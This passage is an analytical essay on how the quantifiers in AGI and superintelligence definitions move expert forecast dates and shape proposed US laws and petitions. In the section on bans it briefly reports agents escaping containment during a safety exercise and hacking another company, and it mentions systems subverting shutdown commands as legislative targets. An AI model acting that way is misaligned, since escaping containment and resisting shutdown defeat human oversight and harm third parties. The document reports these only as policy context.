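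By November 2026 the strengths had grown further. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, mentions a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, among the news alarming people in the AI industry. The weaknesses had become harder to describe. Ethan Mollick, an entrepreneurship professor who tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its launch, wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing) that the unevenness was no longer about simple errors.

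Mollick defined AGI as an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer. The invented machine would meet this definition whether "most" is measured by tasks or by wages, because it is above the median in work that makes up 70 per cent of tasks and 83 per cent of wages. This assumes that people can do that work with a computer. Mollick judged Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI because it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

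For example, he asked Fable to conduct an original study in entrepreneurship. He thought the result was better than he would expect from second-year PhD students, but it wasn't publishable. The paper ran to 182 pages because Fable added a new analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything. In another trial, it turned a notoriously difficult 1941 literature course into an accurate but "joyless" website, and identified the problem only after he pointed it out.

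A weakness of this kind can affect the covered share in a way the invented profile leaves out. Suppose every task has ten steps, and a machine does nine of them better than an expert but always needs a person to decide what to cut. The machine covers 90 per cent of the work, and so "most" of it, if the share is counted by steps, but 0 if it is counted by finished tasks, because the machine can't finish any task to an expert's standard without help.

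These were one user's trials, and no human experts did the same tasks for comparison. Mollick also found it hard to tell whether some failures came from the model or from his vague instructions. His account is better evidence of where the gaps were than of how much work they affected, which one must know to apply a definition that says "most".

### Six verdicts on one claim

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, by J. E. Aguilera Briones, tests the claim that current AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones wrote the claim as a typical version of arguments from 2023 to 2025, then judged it by five kinds of definition and by the view that AGI has no single definition.

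| Basis of the definition | Example | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | better than people at a chosen set of tasks | AGI, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Economic substitution | OpenAI's Charter | undecided without evidence that AI can replace workers broadly |
| Levels of capability | DeepMind's levels | "Emerging", below Competent AGI |
| Human ability tests | *A Definition of AGI* | not AGI |
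| Efficiency at learning new skills | François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles | not AGI |
| No single definition | the view that "intelligence" reflects people's values | no yes-or-no answer |

The first and fourth rows differ because of the quantifier. Both can use the well-educated adult as the reference group, but the claim requires superiority on only "many" tasks, while the test-based definition requires parity across the whole profile. Combining the human standard from one definition with the quantifier from the other can make the case for AGI look much stronger than either definition allows.

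Other differences in the table have little to do with quantifiers. Chollet's definition measures how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks, so a system that did all familiar tasks perfectly could still fail it. The verdict under the economic definition is undecided because evidence is missing, and better data on work could settle it without a change in wording.

One person chose the definitions, sorted them into groups and did all the scoring. Aguilera Briones acknowledges this and says that other evaluators would have to repeat the exercise to validate it. A second way of grouping the definitions still produced conflicting verdicts, but the same person devised that grouping too. The evidence also dates from 2024 and 2025. For instance, the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 per cent of a private set of ARC-AGI puzzles, but that result is weak evidence about the systems of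 late 2026.

A supporter of the claim could reply that the stricter definitions require too much, since human-like memory and skill at unfamiliar puzzles may seem irrelevant if AI can already do most of an educated adult's paid work. Aguilera Briones accepts that this reply has force but treats it as an argument for choosing the performance or economic definition. Further test results could show whether a system meets the chosen definition, but the supporter would still have to defend the choice.

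## How forecast dates move with the wording

The quantifier in a definition of AGI also affects when forecasters expect a machine to meet it. Measuring this effect requires asking the same people about the same tasks and changing only the share that machines must be able to do. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) did almost exactly this in *Forecasting Transformative AI*. They surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and received 164 complete responses. They asked when AI systems would collectively be able to do 50, 90 and 99 per cent of human tasks at least as well as a typical human, and defined human tasks as all the distinct tasks that people are currently paid to do.

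| Share of human tasks | Median wait for a 50% chance | Year | Respondents who in effect answered "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 years | 2028 | 5 |
| 90% | 25 years | 2043 | 6 |
| 99% | 50 years | 2068 | 15 |

Raising the threshold from 90 to 99 per cent doubles the forecast wait, moving the date from 2043 to 2068. Both percentages are reasonable readings of "virtually all" (the AI Futures Project uses 95 per cent of remote jobs), so a forecaster who uses that phrase without a number could mean either date. "All" would presumably give an even later date, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues didn't ask about it.

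The 25-year difference is somewhat uncertain. Respondents saw the percentages in ascending order, so they may have felt they should add many years each time. The mean answers were about 22, 65 and 78 years, so the gap between 90 and 99 per cent was only about 13 years.

Respondents also gave dates for a single "broadly capable" system, with medians of 32.5 years for 90 per cent of tasks and 50 years for 99 per cent. Requiring one system instead of a collection added 7.5 years to the median for 90 per cent of tasks but did not change the median for 99 per cent.

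The choice of respondents mattered about as much as the step from 90 to 99 per cent. One of the three conferences was about human-level AI. Even after adjusting for occupation, region and gender, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that its attendees expected the 90 and 99 per cent levels to take roughly half as many years as other respondents did.

### "Almost all", "every" and "most"

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) also put a number on the quantifier in *Forecasting AI Progress*. In a survey conducted mostly in autumn 2019, they asked authors from two leading machine-learning conferences when machines would collectively be able to do "almost all tasks (>90% of all tasks)" of economic relevance better than the median person paid to do them. The combined forecast of 289 researchers gave a 50 per cent chance by 2060.

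That is 17 years later than the 2018 survey's date for 90 per cent. Beating the median paid worker is harder than matching a typical human, which may explain part of the difference. The two surveys also reached different people, and nobody can tell how much each factor contributed.

Zhang and colleagues put a stricter question to 49 researchers who had taken part in a 2016 survey by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. They reused the wording of that survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which had asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The 49 researchers' combined date was 2076, which is 16 years later than the date for "almost all".

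The word "every" is not the only possible cause of the 16-year difference. The same 49 people had answered the same question in 2016, when their date was 2062. Their date had since moved by 14 years with no change in wording, though the shift was not statistically significant in such a small group. The stricter question also included a requirement that machines be cheaper than people and an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

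Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the whole 2016 sample by their own method and got a date of 2058 for "every task". Their new respondents' date for "almost all" was two years later, 2060, although "almost all" is easier to satisfy than "every".

Wording that uses "most" doesn't reliably produce earlier dates than wording that uses "every". In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Toby Walsh used the wording of an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom to ask when a computer could carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median dates for a 50 per cent chance were 2065 among AI experts and 2061 among robotics experts. AI Impacts had originally reported 2061 for "every task".

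Walsh also put his question to readers of an online article about a poker program, and their median was 2039. For a 90 per cent chance, the readers' median was 2060 and the robotics experts' was 2118. Both groups answered the same question, so the 58-year difference is due to who answered.

### "Every task" and "all occupations"

The largest gap is between forecasts for two questions that both use a universal quantifier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the AI Impacts survey of 2,778 respondents in autumn 2023. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do "every task" better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when this would be true of all occupations, which the survey called "full automation of labor". The combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

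If occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the forecast date for "all occupations" should be no later than the date for "every task". It is 69 years later. The quantifier can't explain this gap, because "all" and "every" mean the same thing here.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap, but they suggest several possible causes:

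- Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Respondents may have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work.
- Some may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although both questions asked only about feasibility.
- Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over.

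The last of these seems especially plausible. The date for "all" depends on the hardest case, and only the people asked about occupations had to think of a hard case. Those asked about "every task" may have pictured ordinary tasks and given a date that better fits "most tasks".

Forecasts for individual tasks give some support to this explanation. Respondents expected machines to need 27 years to solve long-standing problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, but only 24 years to do "every task". If "every task" includes solving these problems, machines can't do every task before they solve them. However, different groups of respondents gave the two figures. The definition also requires machines only to do better than human workers, who haven't solved most of these problems.

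The form of a question can move the date even when the definition stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the year by which the "every task" milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. The first group's forecasts put a 50 per cent chance 17 years away, and the second group's 34 years away. The published date of 2047 gives the two groups equal weight, so it depends partly on that choice.

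Accounts of the survey sometimes change its wording. In their chapter on forecasting methods, Sarma and colleagues describe the question about tasks as being about "most human professions", which is Müller and Bostrom's wording. This makes the 69-year gap look like the difference between "most" and "all". In their summary, they correctly give the wording as every task, but say that full automation of labour also requires economic deployment, which respondents were told to ignore.

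AI Impacts has asked both questions four times. It published the latest results in September 2026, based on answers from 1,580 researchers in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, the new dates are 2042 for every task and 2098 for all occupations.

| When researchers answered | "Every task" | "All occupations" | Gap |
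|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2136 | about 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap between the dates for every task and for occupations has narrowed since 2022, but it is still larger than any change in the every-task date between surveys. News reports and summaries usually quote only the earlier date. Grace (2022) acknowledged in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that leaving the answers about occupations out of that year's main forecast biased it.

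The older dates now mainly show how opinion has changed, and even the latest answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts sampled from.

### Forecasts from 2026

More recent dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute and the forecasting website Metaculus. The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, economists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports answers from April and May 2026, and the Metaculus dates are from late July.

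| Forecast | What AI must do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | the same | 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | pass four tests: a conversation test, a language test, a school-level mathematics exam and an Atari game | August 2028 |
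| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | pass four harder tests: a two-hour conversation test, a broad knowledge exam, programming problems and assembling a model car | October 2032 |

LEAP's experts and superforecasters were given the same wording, so the three-year gap between their dates reflects a difference between people. The four-year gap between the two Metaculus questions is mostly due to wording, since both dates come from the same website at the same time, though not from exactly the same forecasters. Each Metaculus question requires a single system to pass all four of the question's tests, so the gap comes from differences in the tests, not the quantifier.

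To pass the knowledge exam, a system must score at least 75 per cent in every subject and average at least 90 per cent. A high average therefore can't make up for a very poor result in one subject, although it can in some of the scores researchers have proposed for AGI.

The gap between LEAP and Metaculus is harder to interpret. LEAP's standard covers every mainly non-physical occupation, while a machine could pass all the Metaculus tests and still be unable to do most jobs. Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasting websites need criteria they can check, which narrows the target and probably makes their dates earlier than those of expert surveys. But the forecasters also differ, and nobody has asked either group the other's exact question.

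LEAP's dates are also conditional on most of the panel agreeing, before 2100, that AGI exists, and the median panellist gave that an 80 per cent chance. The date of 2050 therefore implies roughly a 40 per cent chance overall by then (half of 80 per cent), and an unconditional median would be later. The AI Impacts forecasts instead use curves that eventually reach 100 per cent, which assumes that the event will happen at some point.

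Metaculus's forecast dates have changed far more over time than they differ between its two questions today. According to Sarma and colleagues, its median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

In October 2026, the technology news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers using a much looser quantifier. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. Under this definition, 22.3 per cent of respondents said AGI already existed, and another 24.3 per cent expected it within two years.

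Cybernews also asked about superintelligence, which it defined as considerably exceeding the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. Only 5.9 per cent said it existed. Both definitions use "a wide range", so the drop from 22.3 to 5.9 per cent comes mainly from the tougher reference group and the larger margin. However, the sample is so small that 5.9 per cent is only about six people.

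### How long the last tasks take

The dates for "most" and "all" will be far apart only if machines take a long time to master the last tasks. Respondents to the 2018 survey seem to expect this, because their median dates for 50 and 90 per cent of tasks are 15 years apart, and those for 90 and 99 per cent are 25 years apart.

But the forecast pace looks much steadier if we track *r*, the share of tasks that machines can't yet do. It falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in the first period and from 0.1 to 0.01 in the second, halving about every seven years in both. That still leaves "all" a long way off. On a list of 100,000 equally weighted tasks, 99 per cent coverage leaves 1,000, and at this rate it would take about another 70 years to get down to the last one.

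A more recent projection also has progress slowing near the end, but the last stretch takes years instead of decades. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) uses thousands of workers' evaluations of AI output to estimate how often AI succeeds at text-based work tasks. If recent progress continues, by 2030 AI would complete most of these tasks at a minimally sufficient quality 88 to 97 per cent of the time. It could reach near-perfect success at the quality of an average worker by 2035.

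The projection slows down near the top because it uses a logistic curve, in which the odds of success grow by a constant factor. For example, if a success rate starts at 50 per cent and the odds quadruple at each step, it rises to 80, then 94, then 98.5 per cent, so each step adds fewer percentage points than the one before. The five years between 2030 and 2035 reflect a rise in the required quality as well as the last few percentage points.

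In a 2023 report published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimates how long it would take to go from AI that can automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate 100 per cent. In his takeoff model, AI that can do part of AI research speeds up the research that automates the remaining tasks, which is a reason to expect them to be automated sooner. The result depends on assumptions about how well AI can substitute for human researchers and how quickly hardware gets cheaper and training becomes more efficient.

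Sarma and colleagues report that, under a wide range of assumptions in the model, AI could go from slightly speeding up research to fully replacing human researchers within a few years. They warn that the assumptions about automating research are very uncertain and largely determine the result. Nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested the model. Still, the 2018 survey may have missed this effect altogether. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that experts who work on narrow systems might make such forecasts without imagining AI that does research and development itself.

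A simple calculation, much cruder than Davidson's model, shows how large the effect could be. Suppose machines can do the same share of AI research as of all other work, and do it almost instantly, while people do the rest at the same speed as before. Research then takes a tenth of the time when machines can do 90 per cent of it, and a hundredth when they can do 99 per cent. In general, if *r* is the share of research left to people, research is 1/*r* times as fast.

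Without this help, *r* halves every seven years, so it falls at a rate of about 0.1 × *r* per year. Multiplying by the speed-up, 1/*r*, gives a constant rate of about 0.1, so coverage rises by about ten percentage points a year until it reaches 100 per cent. Going from 90 to 99 per cent takes less than a year, compared with about 23 years without the speed-up.

This result depends on machines learning to do AI research before they master the last of the other tasks. If AI research is itself among the last tasks, machines' help with it comes too late to matter. When the respondents in 2023 named occupations likely to be among the last machines could take over, they chose computer and mathematical jobs more often than any other category.

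More recent interviews suggest a different order. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 AI researchers, who broadly expected AI agents to get better at coding and mathematics and eventually to develop AI autonomously, but disagreed about what would happen after that. Current systems' strength at coding fits this order better than it fits the 2023 answers, although research involves more than writing good code.

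Factors outside the researchers' own work could also limit the speed-up. Sarma and colleagues describe a view in which hardware, data or missing theoretical insights hold back progress even after AI can do all of AI research. If waiting for experiments limited research to three times its current speed, the step from 90 to 99 per cent would take about eight years. Physical tasks could take longer still, since someone has to build and test the robots.

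Sarma and colleagues point out that a machine ahead of people in 80 per cent of domains could be almost an AGI or nowhere near one, depending on the domains where it still falls short. In the simple calculation, going from 80 to 99 per cent takes about 30 years if *r* keeps halving every seven years, and about two years with the full speed-up. A forecaster therefore needs to know which tasks make up the remaining 20 per cent, and whether AI research is one of them.

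## The 2025 superintelligence statement and definitions in law

A forecaster can give one date for "most tasks" and a later one for "all tasks", but a ban on superintelligence needs a single definition so that people know which systems it prohibits.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is the best-known call for a ban, and it leaves the definition of superintelligence open. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last until the public firmly supports going ahead and scientists broadly agree that "it will be done safely and controllably". At one point the Statement's website showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō collected through the same petition.

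The institute's press release for the launch, by Hardin (2026), in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, stresses how varied the signatories are. They include Nobel laureates, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the actor Stephen Fry. (The institute's website dates the release to March 2026, five months after the launch.)

### The demand and the context paragraph

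The sentence in the 2025 statement that calls for a prohibition uses the word "superintelligence" without defining it. The words "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" come from an earlier paragraph, labelled "Context", which describes what many leading AI companies say they want to build.

The context paragraph describes the companies' goal as superintelligence "that can significantly outperform all humans". Most readers will apply this description to the demand too, and the institute presumably expects them to. But there is no comma before "that", so the clause could refer to only one kind of superintelligence, just as "a car that can tow a caravan" refers to only one kind of car. On this reading, a weaker system could also be a superintelligence, and the prohibition would cover it.

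The two conditions, "broad" scientific consensus and "strong" public buy-in, are just as loose. Neither word sets a threshold, so nobody can say whether agreement among 70 per cent of AI scientists would be enough. The scientists would also have to agree that "it" will be done safely. If each of them has a different system in mind, they could all endorse that sentence without agreeing about any one system.

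Hardin words the first condition differently in the press release, where the prohibition lasts until the technology is "reliably safe and controllable". This condition concerns the technology itself rather than scientists' agreement about it, which could come years after a system became safe or could be mistaken.

The release also quotes a warning that AI "could surpass most individuals across most cognitive tasks" within a few years. A machine that beat 60 per cent of people on 60 per cent of tasks would fit that warning but fall far short of outperforming all humans on essentially all tasks. Two people could sign the same demand even if one wanted to stop the weaker machine and the other only the stronger one.

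### Objections to a ban on something undefined

Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* summarises several objections to a ban. Critics argue that superintelligence is "not a single product but an evolving form of knowledge", so the United States could no more outlaw it than it could outlaw mathematics. They also argue that a ban would amount to "unilateral disarmament" in a race with other countries. They prefer incident reporting and audits of high-risk systems.

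The disarmament objection would apply equally to a perfectly precise ban, so it does not concern wording. The objection about knowledge does concern wording, and it is stronger against the Statement than against a statute. The Statement's demand does not specify what an inspector should look for. But training a large model takes many chips and a great deal of electricity, and a law can restrict those without settling what counts as knowledge.

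The Statement's modest purpose partly answers the complaint about vagueness. According to the context paragraph, it aims to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. A numerical threshold would make that harder. People who would put the threshold at 90, 95 and 99 per cent of tasks can all sign the existing sentence, but they would have to settle their disagreement before signing one with a figure in it. They can safely leave it unsettled because misreading a petition carries no criminal penalty.

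Precise wording can also become outdated quickly. In 2023 the institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. That threshold was much clearer than "superintelligence", but leading models passed it long ago. The same request today would apply to the development of ordinary commercial products.

Because the statement is loosely worded, its signatures aren't evidence of support for any particular law. A senator who proposes to ban systems that beat people at "most" tasks can't assume that every signatory agrees, since some may have signed only because they pictured far more powerful systems.

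### A new official meaning

The meaning of an undefined word also depends on other people continuing to use it in the same way. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A week earlier he had told the United Nations that the word "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports.

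The executive order's new term, "super intelligence," for now means the same as "artificial intelligence" in an existing federal statute, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* gives the statutory definition as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments." This definition has no quantifier over tasks, no reference group and no margin, so it includes systems as narrow as spam filters.

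If "superintelligence" had this meaning, the 2025 Statement would call for a prohibition on developing spam filters. No sensible reader would take it that way, but campaigners now have to explain that they use the word differently from the government. A statute avoids this problem if it defines the term itself.

The order also requires the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition of "Super Intelligence" by late November 2026. In the proposal, the adviser must consider whether that definition should replace the existing one for AI. Only Congress can make the change, but if it does, the choice of quantifier could affect which programs existing laws cover. Under a definition that used a phrase such as "most cognitive tasks", laws that now apply to a narrow program for screening job applicants might no longer apply to it.

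On the same day, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite its title, the accord's commitments apply to companies "training and deploying frontier models", in a passage quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The companies promise internal controls and outside audits, which they can carry out without deciding whether a model is superintelligent.

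### "Most" in bills about studying AI

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a definition of superintelligence a few weeks before the Statement appeared. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that has, or that someone can easily modify to have, all of three characteristics:

- It can operate autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended environments and in pursuit of broad objectives.
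- It can do at least as well as people at mental work "across most domains or tasks", and these must include decision-making, learning and adaptive behaviour.
- It can potentially modify or enhance itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control and pose unprecedented risks to humanity.

The second characteristic is far weaker than most academic definitions of superintelligence. It requires a machine to match people on "most" domains or tasks, which is close to what Google DeepMind's researchers call Competent AGI. The phrase "domains or tasks" is also ambiguous, because a machine can match people in most domains and still do worse than them at more than half of all tasks.

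The bill's opening section describes AI as advancing towards "human-level capabilities in virtually all domains", which is a stronger quantifier than the bill uses for superintelligence, supposedly the greater achievement. A system at human level in 60 of 100 domains would have the second characteristic of a superintelligence but would not be at human level in virtually all domains. The other two characteristics therefore have to distinguish superintelligence from ordinary competence, and both depend on words such as "potentially" and "plausibly".

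These weaknesses would do little harm, because the definition would only guide research and no one's legal duties depend on it. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which would advise Congress on whether superintelligence was likely and on how to prevent or manage it, possibly by nationalisation. Developers would have to take part if they had used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a system, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day if they deployed such a system without taking part.

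MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) supports the bill, calling it "an exciting step" with "a handful of small issues". The bill bans nothing, but it would show the government what developers are building. Any later ban, including the worldwide halt to superintelligence development that MIRI wants, would need that information.

"Most" also appears in another U.S. Senate bill, S. 2604, which defines AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". The word "potential" makes this definition broader still, since a system might have that potential long before it reaches that level. The definition is in a provision requiring a government report, so reading it too broadly would at worst make the report longer.

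Congress has already addressed planning for advanced AI in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025. The act set up a committee under the Secretary of Defense to assess where AI is heading and what risks it brings. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* gives January 2027 as the deadline for the committee's report. Like the Hawley–Blumenthal programme, the committee can study a system without first proving that the system has crossed a threshold.

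### Two definitions in twenty days

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence. On 3 September 2026, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary of a bill they had not yet introduced, gave two ways for a system to count as superintelligent. A system would count if it did at least as well as people at mental work across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if it was capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

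The first of these closely follows the wording of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, but Sanders and Casar replaced "most" with "a broad range of" and dropped the conditions on autonomy and self-modification. They also added much heavier consequences. A company could face what they call "the corporate death penalty", a person could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a new federal department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

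The definition had changed by the time Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on 23 September. According to the press release reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the bill defined superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. "Most" had replaced "a broad range", and matching human performance was no longer enough.

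The earlier wording might have banned systems already on sale. More than a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews survey thought that AGI, in the survey's "wide range" sense, already existed. If they were right, at least one existing system would have met the earlier definition, and the government would have destroyed it.

The later wording reduces this risk without removing it, and a prison sentence could depend on which humans the word "human" refers to. The hypothetical machine outperforms the median professional on 70 per cent of cognitive tasks and outperforms everyone on 15 per cent. If each task stands for a separate domain, the machine exceeds a typical professional's performance across most domains, so the bill bans it if that is what "human cognitive performance" means, but not if the phrase means the best human performance.

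Such a law would change how Greg Brockman's welcome to the "AGI era" is read, because the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter also uses "most". A company that claimed to have met that definition would come close to admitting that it had built a banned system.

News reports simplified the definition further. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", and Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes the senator's office on systems that "surpass human intelligence". Neither phrase has a quantifier over tasks, so a reader can't tell whether the bill would ban a machine that beats people at half of all mental work or only one that beats them at nearly everything.

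The bill is still in committee. In September, when Republicans controlled Congress, the Los Angeles Times described it as unlikely to pass. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, which improves the bill's chances of a hearing. Trump, who told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", could still veto it.

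### Too late or too early

A ban applies too late if someone can build a dangerous system that doesn't meet its definition, and too early if the definition covers systems that people already use without serious harm.

A near-universal wording is more likely to apply too late. If Congress copied "essentially all cognitive tasks" into a statute, a developer could legally build a machine that surpassed everyone at hacking, persuasion and AI research, as long as it stayed mediocre at teaching and office management. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that the senator's announcement cited an attack in which OpenAI's agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face. The agents did this without surpassing all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

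Definitions that use "most" or "a wide range" are more likely to apply too early. How much that matters depends on what the law does with the systems they cover. The European Union's AI Act defines a "general-purpose AI model" partly by its ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", which deliberately includes chatbots that millions of people use. Their developers have to write technical documentation and meet other duties but can keep selling the models, whereas a criminal ban with the same wording would make them stop.

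| Text | Term | What the system must do | What follows if it qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | general-purpose AI model | perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" | documentation and other duties |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | artificial superintelligence | match or exceed humans across "most domains or tasks", plus two other conditions | advice to Congress |
| Senate bill S. 2604 | AGI | have the potential to match or exceed humans across "most cognitive tasks" | coverage in a government report |
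| Sanders and Casar, 3 September | artificial superintelligence | match or exceed humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or be able to disempower humanity | permanent ban and destruction |
| Sanders and Casar, 23 September | artificial superintelligence | exceed humans across "most domains", or be able to destroy or disempower humanity | permanent ban and destruction |
| Executive Order 14434 | Super Intelligence | make predictions, recommendations or decisions | a change of name |

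Raising or lowering the threshold can't always prevent both errors. The hacker and AI researcher might outperform people on 30 per cent of tasks, while an office assistant that can't hack or do research could be slightly better than typical professionals on 60 per cent. Any threshold low enough to ban the first machine would also ban the second. The danger here comes from a few particular abilities, which the share of tasks covered doesn't measure.

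Sanders and Casar address this with the second way to qualify. Their bill would ban any system that can destroy or disempower humanity, however few domains it excels in, so it could ban the hacker. In effect, they use the importance reading of "virtually all", with that ability as the only item on the list.

That item is very hard to test. No laboratory can let a system try to overthrow a government, so prosecutors would have to persuade a jury with evidence from smaller experiments. The bill also names some abilities that testers can observe more directly. Gizmodo mentions systems that subvert shutdown commands, and Common Dreams reports that Casar called "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves, a critical target.

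Casar's choice fits Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, which requires only that a machine excel at designing machines. A law that names this ability can apply to such a machine even if it is useless at most other work. But AI companies already use their models to write code for the next ones, so legislators would have to specify how much of the work people must still do.

### What regulators can measure in advance

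A ban on *development* has another difficulty, whichever quantifier the definition uses. Testers can find out how many tasks a system does better than people only after the developer has built it, and if the fears behind the ban are justified, testing it may itself be dangerous.

According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the penalties in the Sanders–Casar bill apply to people who "recklessly breach" certain provisions. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, so prosecutors might not have to show that a developer was certain of the result. They would still have to prove what the developer knew about a system that didn't yet exist.

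Most drafts therefore use stand-ins, which are measurable quantities that tend to go with ability. The most common is the number of arithmetical operations a developer uses to train a model. A developer can estimate it before training begins:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

Suppose a company has 20,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, gets 40 per cent of that speed in practice and trains a system for 90 days. The training would use about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The Sanders–Casar bill would temporarily pause work on systems of 10²⁵ operations or more, including this one. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would not affect it, because that bill's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, which would take about 145 days to reach.

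The pause would restrict existing products less than the permanent ban would. The Standard reports that companies could not train, modify or fine-tune the systems covered by the pause, or deploy unreleased ones, until a new department was fully staffed and had made safety rules. A chatbot already on the market could apparently stay there unchanged. This makes a low threshold easier to defend, since pausing too early would delay improvements but wouldn't destroy anything.

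Computing power is an imperfect guide to ability. A company could use 10²⁶ operations to train a weather model that can't write a sentence. Training methods also improve. If developers each year needed only a third as much computing power as the year before to reach the same level of ability, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take 10²⁵ in about two years. The Hawley–Blumenthal threshold would no longer cover that model, even though it would be as capable as one covered today.

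Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the head of the new department would adjust the threshold every year. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. Annual adjustment can keep up with the technology, while requiring a vote prevents an official from quietly changing the definition after meeting a company's lobbyists. A statute could combine the two methods by letting officials lower the threshold without Congress but requiring a vote to raise it.

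MIRI's own draft of an international agreement also limits the computing power that developers may use for training. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* avoids the word "superintelligence" and bases its rules on terms such as "frontier model", "large frontier developer" and "catastrophic risk".

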